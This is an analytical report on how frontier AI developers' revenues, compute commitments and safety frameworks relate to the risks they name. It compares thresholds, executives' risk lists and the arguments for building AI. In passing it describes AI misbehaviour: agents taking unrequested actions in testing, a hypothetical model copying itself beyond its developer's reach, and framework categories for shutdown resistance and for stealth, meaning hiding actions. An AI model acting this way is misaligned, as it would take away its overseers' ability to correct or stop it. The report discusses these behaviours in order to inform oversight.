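# How AI companies justify their safety work, and how the risks they name relate to commercial pressure

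## Who builds frontier AI, and how does it pay?

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. There are only a few, mostly in the United States and China. Their models answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long jobs on a computer with little supervision. Several of these companies also warn, publicly and at length, that the technology could cost people their jobs, arm criminals or escape human control. They spend money on making it safer, cite that work as a reason they should be the ones to build it, and sell the result in a fast and expensive race. Observers disagree about how the warnings and safety work relate to the business. Some think the warnings are sincere, and others see them as marketing. Some think safety is simply good business, or that competition leaves any single firm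 little choice. Much of the dispute depends on who owns the companies and where their money comes from.

### The companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, do little except build and sell AI. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives its name as "Anthropic, PBC". PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The law does not require them to put the purpose first, so the company's priorities depend largely on who chooses the directors. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit, and since 2025 it has run its business through a public benefit corporation that the non-profit controls. It is still private and plans to list its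 shares in 2027, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026).

Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, is a division of Google, whose listed parent company, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising. Meta, which owns Facebook, also develops models in-house. Alphabet and Meta are both ordinary corporations. xAI, the maker of Grok, belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Mistral is a private company based in Paris. The Chinese developers include Alibaba, a listed retail and cloud computing group, and DeepSeek, a private company that grew out of a hedge fund.

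### Four kinds of harm

Four terms cover most of what these companies warn about.

*Misuse* is harm that people do using an AI system. For example, a thief with little training could use a model to find a security flaw in a hospital's network and write the code to get in.

*Misalignment* means that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. Alphabet told investors about a mild case in its October 2026 quarterly filing. Its AI agents (models that act on a computer as well as answer) had sometimes done things in testing that nobody asked for, as reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

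*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. For example, a model might copy itself onto servers its developer cannot reach, so that switching off the original would not stop the copies. Misalignment could lead to loss of control, but it doesn't always, because a developer who notices a misaligned agent in a test can normally shut it down.

*Economic disruption* covers job losses, falling wages and the concentration of wealth. An insurer that replaces its claims staff with AI agents is a small example. The product works as the customer wanted, so the harm involves neither a malfunction nor a crime.

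### What they sell

Most people encounter these companies through a subscription. inter.capital, a site for investors, lists Claude Pro at $20 a month and Claude Max at $100 to $200. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users and gets about half of its revenue from consumers and half from businesses, according to *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg and *Wall Street Journal* reports. OpenAI also sells advertising, which currently brings in about $3 billion a year, or 6% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (虎嗅网, 2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site. Anthropic has no advertising business and no plan for one, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

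Programmers pay for access through an application programming interface, or API. Their own software sends text to the model and receives a reply, and the bill rises with the amount of text. They can often switch to a rival's new model by changing a small part of their program, so it is fairly easy for them to leave.

Large organisations sign enterprise contracts to buy seats for their staff or to reserve a fixed amount of capacity at a fixed rate, which inter.capital describes as the highest-margin part of the business. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 11,900 customers worth more than $100,000 a year each when it filed its prospectus, up from 950 in September 2025. Writing software seems to account for much of the heavy spending. Annualised revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rose from $1 billion to $2.5 billion between November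 2025 and February 2026, according to inter.capital. Enterprise users who do not write code spend under $75 a month on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

Annualised revenue is a company's revenue from a recent period, which may be a quarter or a single day, scaled up to twelve months. There is no standard method for calculating it, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini what method it uses.

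### Revenue and profit

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter it was $16.8 billion, according to a Bloomberg figure cited by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion in all of 2025, according to leaked accounts summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. It was about $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $10 billion in the third.

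Anthropic's $16.8 billion looks well ahead of OpenAI's $10 billion, but the two companies count revenue differently. When a cloud provider such as Amazon resells Claude, Anthropic includes the sale in its own revenue. For some of its partners, OpenAI counts only the share it keeps, as 凤凰网 explains. Some of the gap therefore comes from this difference in accounting, but the published figures do not show how much.

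Anthropic and OpenAI differ more sharply on profit. Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion in the first half of the year, about 10% of revenue. Under standard accounting rules it lost $80 billion, but Tully traces nearly all of that to notes convertible into shares, which became a larger liability on paper as the company's value rose. Its operations generated $3.93 billion of cash in those six months. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, slightly more than its revenue. It expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year, 80% more than it forecast in January, and another $40 billion next year.

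Google is harder to compare because Alphabet does not report what Gemini earns. The closest figure it reports is for Google Cloud, which sells AI models and computing capacity along with ordinary data storage. Cloud revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and its operating income tripled to $11.1 billion (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Search and related advertising brought in twice as much as Cloud, $63.4 billion out of a total of $127.6 billion, so Alphabet could go a long time without a successful new model and still pay its staff. Its investors are less patient, and the shares fell more than 11% in late trading on the day of those results. Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026) attributes the fall partly to fear that AI will take business from search.

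### Computing capacity, bought years ahead

Training a model and running it for customers both require very large numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that take years to plan, build and connect to power. Developers therefore have to decide years in advance how much capacity they will need, and data centre owners usually want a firm commitment before building.

Anthropic's prospectus lists seven such contracts, worth $630 billion. Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of that amount ($441 billion) and must pay it whether or not it uses the capacity. At the third quarter's pace, $441 billion is about six and a half years of revenue. Mowshowitz puts the full commitments nearer $800 billion, presumably because he counts more agreements. Rijo calculates that at least $269 billion of what Anthropic owes goes to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three also resell Anthropic's models, and Google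 competes with Anthropic as well.

Alphabet's purchase commitments are larger in absolute terms, at $924.4 billion for chips, servers, electricity and video rights, but that is less than two years of its revenue. It expects to spend $200 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027, and its free cash flow has turned negative. According to the leaked accounts, OpenAI's total costs in 2025 were $34 billion, and close to half of that went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing.

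Spending on computing can pay off quickly. At the end of 2025, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. In the second quarter of 2026, it took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or more than two dollars in revenue for each dollar spent. But contracts fix the computing costs, so those costs would not fall with revenue.

### What a delay costs

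A new model probably earns the most while it is the one customers want, from its release until something better appears. That period can be short. OpenAI released GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 only about two months apart, according to the dates 虎嗅网 gives. If a developer holds back a finished model for extra testing, its rivals' release dates don't change, so the delay shortens the period when the model would earn the most.

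Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters, or about 13% a month. If all of that growth depended on new models, releasing each one a month later would have cut third-quarter revenue by roughly $2 billion, to about $14.8 billion. The computing bill, about $1.9 billion a month at the second quarter's rate, would have fallen little if at all. The estimated loss is probably too high in one respect, since some customers would have spent more on the old models anyway, but it also leaves out revenue lost from customers who would have moved to a rival during the delay and not come back.

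OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the rise to demand for the company's more recent models and its enterprise products, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) also cites steep price cuts. Annualised revenue then stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November. That was about 20% below what the company had expected, a shortfall of roughly $1 billion a month.

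Forlini, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the poor reception of GPT-6.2 was at least partly to blame. Customers do seem to have been less interested in it, since 虎嗅网 reports that it drew 5.9% of API spending, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same point after its launch. But GPT-6.2 came out on November 17, about seven weeks into the flat stretch, so its reception cannot explain October. For most of that stretch, OpenAI's newest model was GPT-6, from September, while competitors kept releasing new ones. A delay would look much like this from outside, although the revenue figures come from anonymous sources and there were surely other causes.

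Anthropic had a milder version of the same trouble. Its growth fell from more than 140% in the second quarter to about 45% in the third. Mowshowitz links this to a period when its models compared less well with OpenAI's in practical use. He also mentions customers' difficulties with one model's data retention terms and a possible summer lull.

The companies could still afford a short delay. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, and a source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet. Either could safely absorb a one-month delay costing $2 billion. A year's delay would be riskier for a company that owes $441 billion for capacity it cannot return and whose customers can leave quickly.

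### Where companies speak about risk

AI companies make public statements about danger in several forms, each of which carries a different legal risk. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. A model report, often called a system card, is published with a new model and describes its results on those tests. A prospectus is the document a company files before it sells shares to the public.

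| Form | Main readers | Does it bind the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Essays and blog posts by executives | The public, journalists, officials, possible recruits | No |
| Safety frameworks | Researchers, regulators, business customers | Largely voluntary, and the company can rewrite its own. California's SB 53, a law of 2025, added fines for large developers that break theirs |
| Model reports | Researchers, customers, journalists | They describe one model and promise little about the next. False claims can bring legal action |
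| Prospectuses and later filings | Investors, their lawyers, financial regulators | Material omissions or false statements can lead to liability. There is no duty to reduce the risks described |
| Testimony | Legislators and the press | Knowingly lying to the US Congress is a crime. A forecast or a stated intention binds nobody |

The framework is the only one of these documents whose main purpose is to state what the company will do. A prospectus carries heavier penalties, but they are for giving investors inaccurate information, and its warnings are primarily about investors' money. Chakravorti (2026) criticizes this focus on investors in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* and calls for a second document addressed to everyone else.

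The evidence is also uneven between companies. Anthropic has disclosed its contracts, margins and risks in a filing of more than 400 pages. Alphabet reports every quarter, but its AI work is spread through a much larger business. OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus, and most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks.

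## Which risks do the companies name, and in what order?

AI companies mostly agree on which dangers to name. It is harder to tell which ones they put first, because a company can rank a risk in at least four ways. It can put the risk at the top of a document or speech, state a probability, assign people and money to the problem, or set a threshold, meaning a level of capability at which it promises to add protections or hold a model back. Listing a risk first requires no sacrifice, and stating a probability opens the company to a little criticism, since critics can quote it later. Thresholds and budgets can require large sacrifices, because they may delay a product or take engineers away from one.

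### One company, several orders

Anthropic's own publications list the risks in different orders. Its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a table of four thresholds. The first covers models that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new ones. The third covers misaligned systems in sensitive positions, and the fourth covers the automation of research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August under the same policy, starts with misalignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), mentions cyberattacks first, then biological weapons, then loss of control.

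The order of the risks probably means little. The table seems to run roughly from abilities that models already have to ones they may gain later, and any essay has to put one risk first.

Anthropic expresses most of its probabilities in words. In the August report, it calls severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment "very unlikely" and the expected harm from known misalignment "low". Amodei once gave a number, telling an Axios event in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going very badly. In his November 2026 essay, he objects to the idea of a fixed, random probability of disaster because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. The two positions are compatible, since a forecast can include a guess about how people will behave. But the 25% covers every way things could go badly, so it does not show whether misuse worries him more than loss of control.

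Surprisingly, none of the four thresholds is for cyberattacks. A 2025 version of the policy listed cyber operations as a risk under assessment. Anthropic now limits them through its usage policy and technical safeguards, and recently extended both to cover new ways of breaking widely used encryption (*Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*). Yet Anthropic seems to have kept its Mythos model from general release in early 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks and grades nine developers. It reports that Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws across almost every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for as little as $50 a run. A successor with more safeguards reached the public in June.

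Anthropic's policy does set a threshold for automated research, and on November 10 the company told investors that it had reached this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the prospectus paragraph about this decision and found that Anthropic based it on what it expects from future models. At this threshold, the policy commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, tests of its models' behaviour and public reports, but does not list a pause. Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models at the end of November (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

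So a risk without a threshold delayed a product, while the response listed for a threshold Anthropic has met would leave its products on sale. Staffing and spending on each type of risk might show which one the company takes most seriously, but developers seldom publish those figures. Page counts are a poor substitute, but the misalignment part of the August report runs to more than sixty pages.

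### The frameworks compared

The second *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, had more than 100 expert contributors. It finds that most frameworks concentrate on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In practice, the last of these often means AI research done by AI. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable ones with little human work, so that all the other dangers arrive sooner.

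The table below compares the frameworks. The OpenAI row is based on its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the Google row is based on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The Meta and xAI rows are based on Bengio and colleagues' summary of the companies' 2025 frameworks, with one later change that the Future of Life Institute notes.

| Developer | Risks with thresholds | Risks mentioned without a threshold | Not on the list |
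|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, known and new; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | "Other concerns", left to its usage policy and its research on social effects | Cyberattacks; nuclear and radiological weapons; job losses; discrimination |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Research categories, including models that copy themselves | Manipulation; job losses; discrimination |
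| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | CBRN; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment, at a lower "tracked" level | Other risks, left to Google's general practices | Job losses; discrimination |
| Meta (2025) | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons. By mid-2026, also provisions on loss of control | – | Manipulation and automated research (in 2025); job losses; discrimination |
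| xAI (2025) | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | – | Automated research; job losses; discrimination |
| Mistral | No full framework published | – | – |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | No framework published | – | – |

Although CBRN includes nuclear weapons, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta set thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, presumably because uranium is harder to get than advice on building a nuclear bomb.

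Similar thresholds can also lead to different actions. Meta does not release a model that reaches its "high" level, and it stops development at "critical". OpenAI halts development at its "critical" level until the right safeguards exist. Google DeepMind can judge the risk of a release acceptable partly because other public models are just as capable and have few protections, so one more adds little danger. xAI sets its thresholds as scores on public tests, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a bad score to a decision about release. It also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so loss of control ranks very low in the company's staffing, although it ranks high on its list of risks.

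A company may address a risk even if its framework has no category for it. OpenAI's framework has no separate category for misalignment, but a high rating for cyber capability triggers safeguards against misalignment, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version. The lack of a framework doesn't prove that a company ignores a risk either. Seventeen Chinese companies made joint safety pledges in December 2024, and the Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. But when a company has no framework, outsiders have no standard to hold it to.

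*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes common thresholds for cyber risk, biological risk and automated AI research. It describes the thresholds developers use now as ad hoc, with limited justification. If that is right, the shared list of risks is better evidence of what the companies have agreed to watch than of how dangerous they think each risk is.

### What they added in 2025 and 2026

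By November 2025 at least 12 companies had frameworks, more than twice as many as at the start of the year, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025). Several companies also added risks to their lists. That September Google added harmful manipulation, the use of a very persuasive model to change people's beliefs and behaviour when the stakes are high. It also added models that might resist being shut down (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). OpenAI added models that copy themselves and adapt without help.

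The companies' additions in 2026 mostly concern what a model might do on its own. Google DeepMind introduced tracked levels to catch significant risks before they become severe. One of these levels covers stealth and situational awareness, roughly a model's ability to hide its actions and work out its situation. Meta added provisions on loss of control. Between April and July, Anthropic changed the heading of one row in its table from "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" to one that refers to misaligned AI systems.

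The law prompted some of this, and new evidence about models may have too. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) covers cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks named in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still calls the foundation of its approach, has no tracked category for manipulation or loss of control. OpenAI removed its persuasion category in April 2025, and regulators have in effect brought that risk back through the second framework.

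By signing the same EU code, Mistral formally accepted the four risks. However, the Future of Life Institute reports that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the dangers of frontier AI.

### What the leaders list

Executives discuss risks more freely than their companies' frameworks do. Amodei gave the fullest list in "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay of January 2026. He asks the reader to imagine a country of geniuses appearing in a data centre, then considers what a national security adviser should worry about. He names five risks, in this order: the AI systems might act on goals of their own, individuals might use them for mass destruction, a state or a company might use them to seize power, they might disrupt the economy, and rapid change might have indirect effects that nobody foresees. In the part on mass destruction, he says biology worries him most.

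Anthropic's framework covers this list unevenly. It sets thresholds for misaligned systems and biological weapons, but not for economic disruption or the indirect effects. It addresses the seizure of power only peripherally. Anthropic recommends that, if research becomes automated, every frontier developer restrict what its own insiders, including the chief executive, can do with the models, but it doesn't commit to following such industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

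Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, gave a shorter list at a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025. He feared that a hostile group would get superintelligent AI first and misuse it, that people would lose control of a system, and that society would slowly come to depend on AI so much that it effectively handed over its decisions. Only the first two resemble anything in OpenAI's frameworks. The third seems hard to detect by testing a single model before release.

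Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind usually warns that bad actors could use AI for harm and that systems could slip out of control as they become more autonomous. In June 2025 he told CNN that misuse worried him more than job losses. He declines to give a probability of catastrophe, beyond calling it non-zero and probably not negligible. Elon Musk put the chance of annihilation at about 20% in February 2025, having earlier said 10 to 20%.

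These numbers are hard to compare. Musk was talking about annihilation, while Amodei's 25% was for things going very badly, which could include outcomes that nearly everyone survives. Neither man gave a time frame or separated misuse from misalignment. The numbers show that both men regard disaster as a real possibility, but they are much weaker evidence about what the companies will do. Musk's figure for annihilation is higher than any Hassabis has been willing to state, yet xAI has a much weaker safety programme than Google DeepMind. The institute's reviewers gave xAI an F overall and Google DeepMind a C.

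### Why job losses have no threshold

Economic disruption is prominent in the speeches, but no framework in the table has a threshold for it. Amodei has repeatedly warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and Altman told the same Federal Reserve audience that some kinds of work, such as customer support, would disappear. The evidence for such forecasts is discussed in a later section.

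OpenAI's rules for choosing risks suggest an innocent explanation for leaving out mass unemployment. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Mass unemployment would easily meet some of these criteria. OpenAI counts hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage as severe, for example. But layoffs spread over years, and a person who loses one job can find another, so the harm is neither immediate nor clearly irreversible. The harm is also hard to trace to one model. An insurer that cuts its claims department may have used three developers' models and some new software, in a year when it wanted to cut costs anyway. If one developer had held its model back, the insurer could have bought another.

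Attribution is difficult, but companies have accepted that difficulty elsewhere. Anthropic has kept its threshold for automated research despite trouble applying it. One of the threshold's two routes depends on whether AI progress as a whole has doubled in speed and whether automation plausibly explains much of that. Staff numbers and computing power are also rising, so the cause is hard to identify. In February Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on its policy page that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold took more subjective judgment than it would like. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later reviewed the August risk report. Anthropic had said publicly that the speed-up was less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the unredacted version that the company's own figures implied 1.97, and thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.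 Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

The other route to the threshold fits the innocent explanation less well. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Anthropic wrote this test of whether AI can replace an occupation because automated research could speed up every other danger, not because of the researchers' salaries. Still, no technical obstacle would stop a company from writing a similar test for accountants or claims handlers and publishing the result before each release.

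The more self-interested explanation is that limiting economic disruption would mean limiting the product. Safeguards against biological weapons inconvenience a few biologists, and most customers never notice them. But many business customers want to buy a model that does an office worker's job for less money. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues describe the conflict more generally, saying that limiting what a model can do may hinder commercial objectives. Their example is coding, which is very valuable but also useful for attacks on computers.

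Commercial interest alone does not explain which risks the companies set thresholds for. If it did, developers should avoid thresholds for dangerous abilities that are also profitable. Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold fits this prediction, since so much of its revenue comes from writing software. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all have cyber thresholds, even though OpenAI and Google also sell coding tools. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for automated research, which also draws on coding ability.

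A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. When a model reaches a cyber threshold, the developer can block requests that look like attacks, check who the customer is, and keep selling the model to everyone else. It can't filter out job losses this way, because the use that displaces workers is the one customers pay for. A single developer could only respond by selling less or selling a worse model. A company could refuse to do that out of greed, but a developer with no interest in profit might also refuse, because automation, unlike a pandemic, can benefit people, for example by making insurance cheaper. Taxes or retraining may also help displaced workers more than a weaker model would.

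Public authorities, which don't sell models, also leave out unemployment. It is not among the four risks named in the EU's code or in the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. This counts against the view that commercial interest is the whole explanation, though AI companies took part in the discussions of both. On balance, the companies seem to omit unemployment more because they have no remedy that leaves the product intact than because it is hard to measure. The lack of a remedy does not excuse them from publishing a measurement. A threshold could trigger a public warning to governments and employers without blocking a sale. Anthropic already promises to share policy recommendations with policymakers when a model could help design new biological weapons.

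### Harms that are already here

Some critics think the companies put the wrong risks first. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, answered an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that talk of powerful future minds drew attention away from harms companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. Critics now make versions of this argument about discrimination, surveillance and the effects of chatbots on children.

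The frameworks support part of the complaint. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 report that unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent get less emphasis than other risks. Only a minority of frameworks cover discrimination or child sexual exploitation, including those from Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, and Cohere, which sells models to businesses. Nvidia lists unlawful discrimination at scale beside cyberattacks and CBRN, and requires approval from more senior staff as a model's risk score rises. Companies can therefore include present harms in their frameworks if they want to.

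Anthropic replies that catastrophic risks "are not the only risks we consider important" and that its usage policy and its research on social effects deal with the others. Google similarly divides risks between its framework and its general practices. This division is sensible because companies need to test for rare disasters before anyone is harmed, whereas they can find discrimination in a hiring tool by looking at whom it rejects, and existing law already forbids much of that discrimination. Usage policies can also constrain what a company does. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, neither of which appears in its table.

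But the division doesn't cover serious harm that happens to one person at a time. Families have brought a growing number of wrongful-death suits against companies including OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm before a suicide. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage on the scale mentioned earlier, so a product could contribute to many separate deaths without any one of them coming close to that definition. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old sued. The change came after the alleged harm, while frameworks are meant to put protections in place beforehand.

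The Future of Life Institute added military use to its measures of current harm this year, and its reviewers criticised Anthropic over a reported link between the company's models and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amodei said that he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. If he did not know what the model had contributed, it is hard to see how he could be sure the use stayed within those lines.

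Critics have a weaker case when they suggest that companies neglect present harms because they are busy with future ones. Seven of the nine developers the institute graded did better on current harms than on existential safety, and the other two, xAI and Mistral, failed both. Anthropic got a B- for current harms and a D+ for existential safety, and OpenAI got a C and a D+. The companies that do most about one kind of danger also tend to do most about the other. Comparing the two sets of grades is rough, though, because the institute cares a great deal about extinction and its measure of current harms mixes privacy, watermarking and benchmark scores.

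Public attention to one AI risk does not seem to reduce attention to others. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and immediate harms remained their greater concern. Work on one risk may still take engineers' time away from others, since a person who spends the year on preventing biological weapons cannot spend it on child safety.

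## Why do companies that fear AI build it?

Several frontier developers defend building a technology they consider dangerous with some or all of the same argument. It has four premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming, whoever builds it.
2. Safety research needs the most capable models, so somebody who cares about safety has to train them.
3. A careful company at the frontier can change how its rivals behave and what the law requires.
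4. These gains outweigh the danger the company adds by speeding up the race.

If all four claims are true, a company that fears AI makes the world safer by building it, but if only the last is false, the company does more harm than good, even if it is sincere.

### Who makes the argument

OpenAI started from the idea that AI was inevitable. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Opponents of OpenAI's later restructuring reproduced the email in *An Open Letter*. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

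OpenAI's charter also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with the project and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI has never stopped competing with anyone on these grounds, and no rival could hold it to the promise because OpenAI also judges which projects are value-aligned.

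According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) calls the need for safety research on frontier models "a major reason Anthropic exists". In his November 2026 essay, Amodei puts more weight on influencing rivals. He hopes for a race to the top, in which one careful company leads others to compete on safety. He adds that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

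In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in early 2023, Altman also argued that the public should meet a series of gradually stronger systems instead of one sudden leap, so that people have time to try them, adjust the economy and write rules. On this view, releasing a model is itself a safety measure. Anthropic had just done nearly the opposite. It trained the first Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and released it after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Gradual release makes sense if the steps are slow enough for people to respond. GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 came about two months apart, so a school or a regulator would hardly have finished studying the first before the second arrived.

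The same essay named two protections against greed: a cap on investors' returns, and a non-profit that could override the business. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, and it now says profit helps the mission. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, commercial success makes the non-profit's stake worth more, and the non-profit will spend the money on philanthropy, starting with a $25 billion commitment that includes work on curing diseases. This philanthropy may do a lot of good, but it gives no reason to think OpenAI's models will be safer than anyone else's.

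OpenAI's leaders have also become more positive about competition. In its charter, OpenAI feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman write that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they think it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Competition could be healthy in general and dangerous only in the last stage before AGI, but that wouldn't easily reconcile the two views, because the 2026 essay is about the approach to superintelligence, which is at least as late a stage as the one described in the charter.

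Google DeepMind's stated mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, and Demis Hassabis mostly defends the work by what it could do for science and medicine. The company rarely claims that the world needs it at the frontier to make AI safer. Hassabis told the *Guardian* in August 2025 that AI would have stayed in the lab for longer if it had been up to him. Mistral's leaders play down the dangers of AI, so they have less need to justify building it despite them.

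### Is powerful AI coming anyway?

AI development would probably continue without any single company. If Anthropic had closed this year, Alphabet, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers would have carried on. But every developer can reason this way, and each one that builds AI for this reason makes the reasoning more accurate for the rest. Distrust of other developers has so far led to three new ones. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, Anthropic's founders wanted an alternative to OpenAI, and Musk started xAI in 2023 as an alternative to both.

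The argument that AI is inevitable also leaves open when it will arrive, and Anthropic's founders may have brought that date forward. *Core views* says that several of them developed scaling laws in 2019, which showed that models improve predictably with more computation and data. The same team then led the training of GPT-3, which they call "arguably the first modern 'large' language model". Google had invented the underlying design and had its own chatbots, but it released none to the general public until ChatGPT's success in late 2022 alarmed its managers. Somebody would surely have built large language models without Anthropic's founders, but it might have taken a few years longer, which would have given safety researchers more time.

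Amodei thinks a pause in AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and proposes policy. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have the United States resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

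Amodei now wants governments to set speed limits on AI, and he supports talks with China while keeping controls on chip exports. His support for speed limits makes it harder for him to argue that a pause is infeasible, since a government that can check whether companies are going slowly can probably check whether they have stopped. His larger disagreement with Lifland seems to be over how much time safety requires. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small" and seldom mentions international coordination as a condition.

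Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, written as So8res (2026), he is not sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to do it more safely than your competitors. But he thinks anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater one to change the circumstances that seem to force the choice. If he is right, companies that build AI because they think it is inevitable have reason to lobby for a slowdown at least as hard as they build.

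### Could safety researchers use smaller models?

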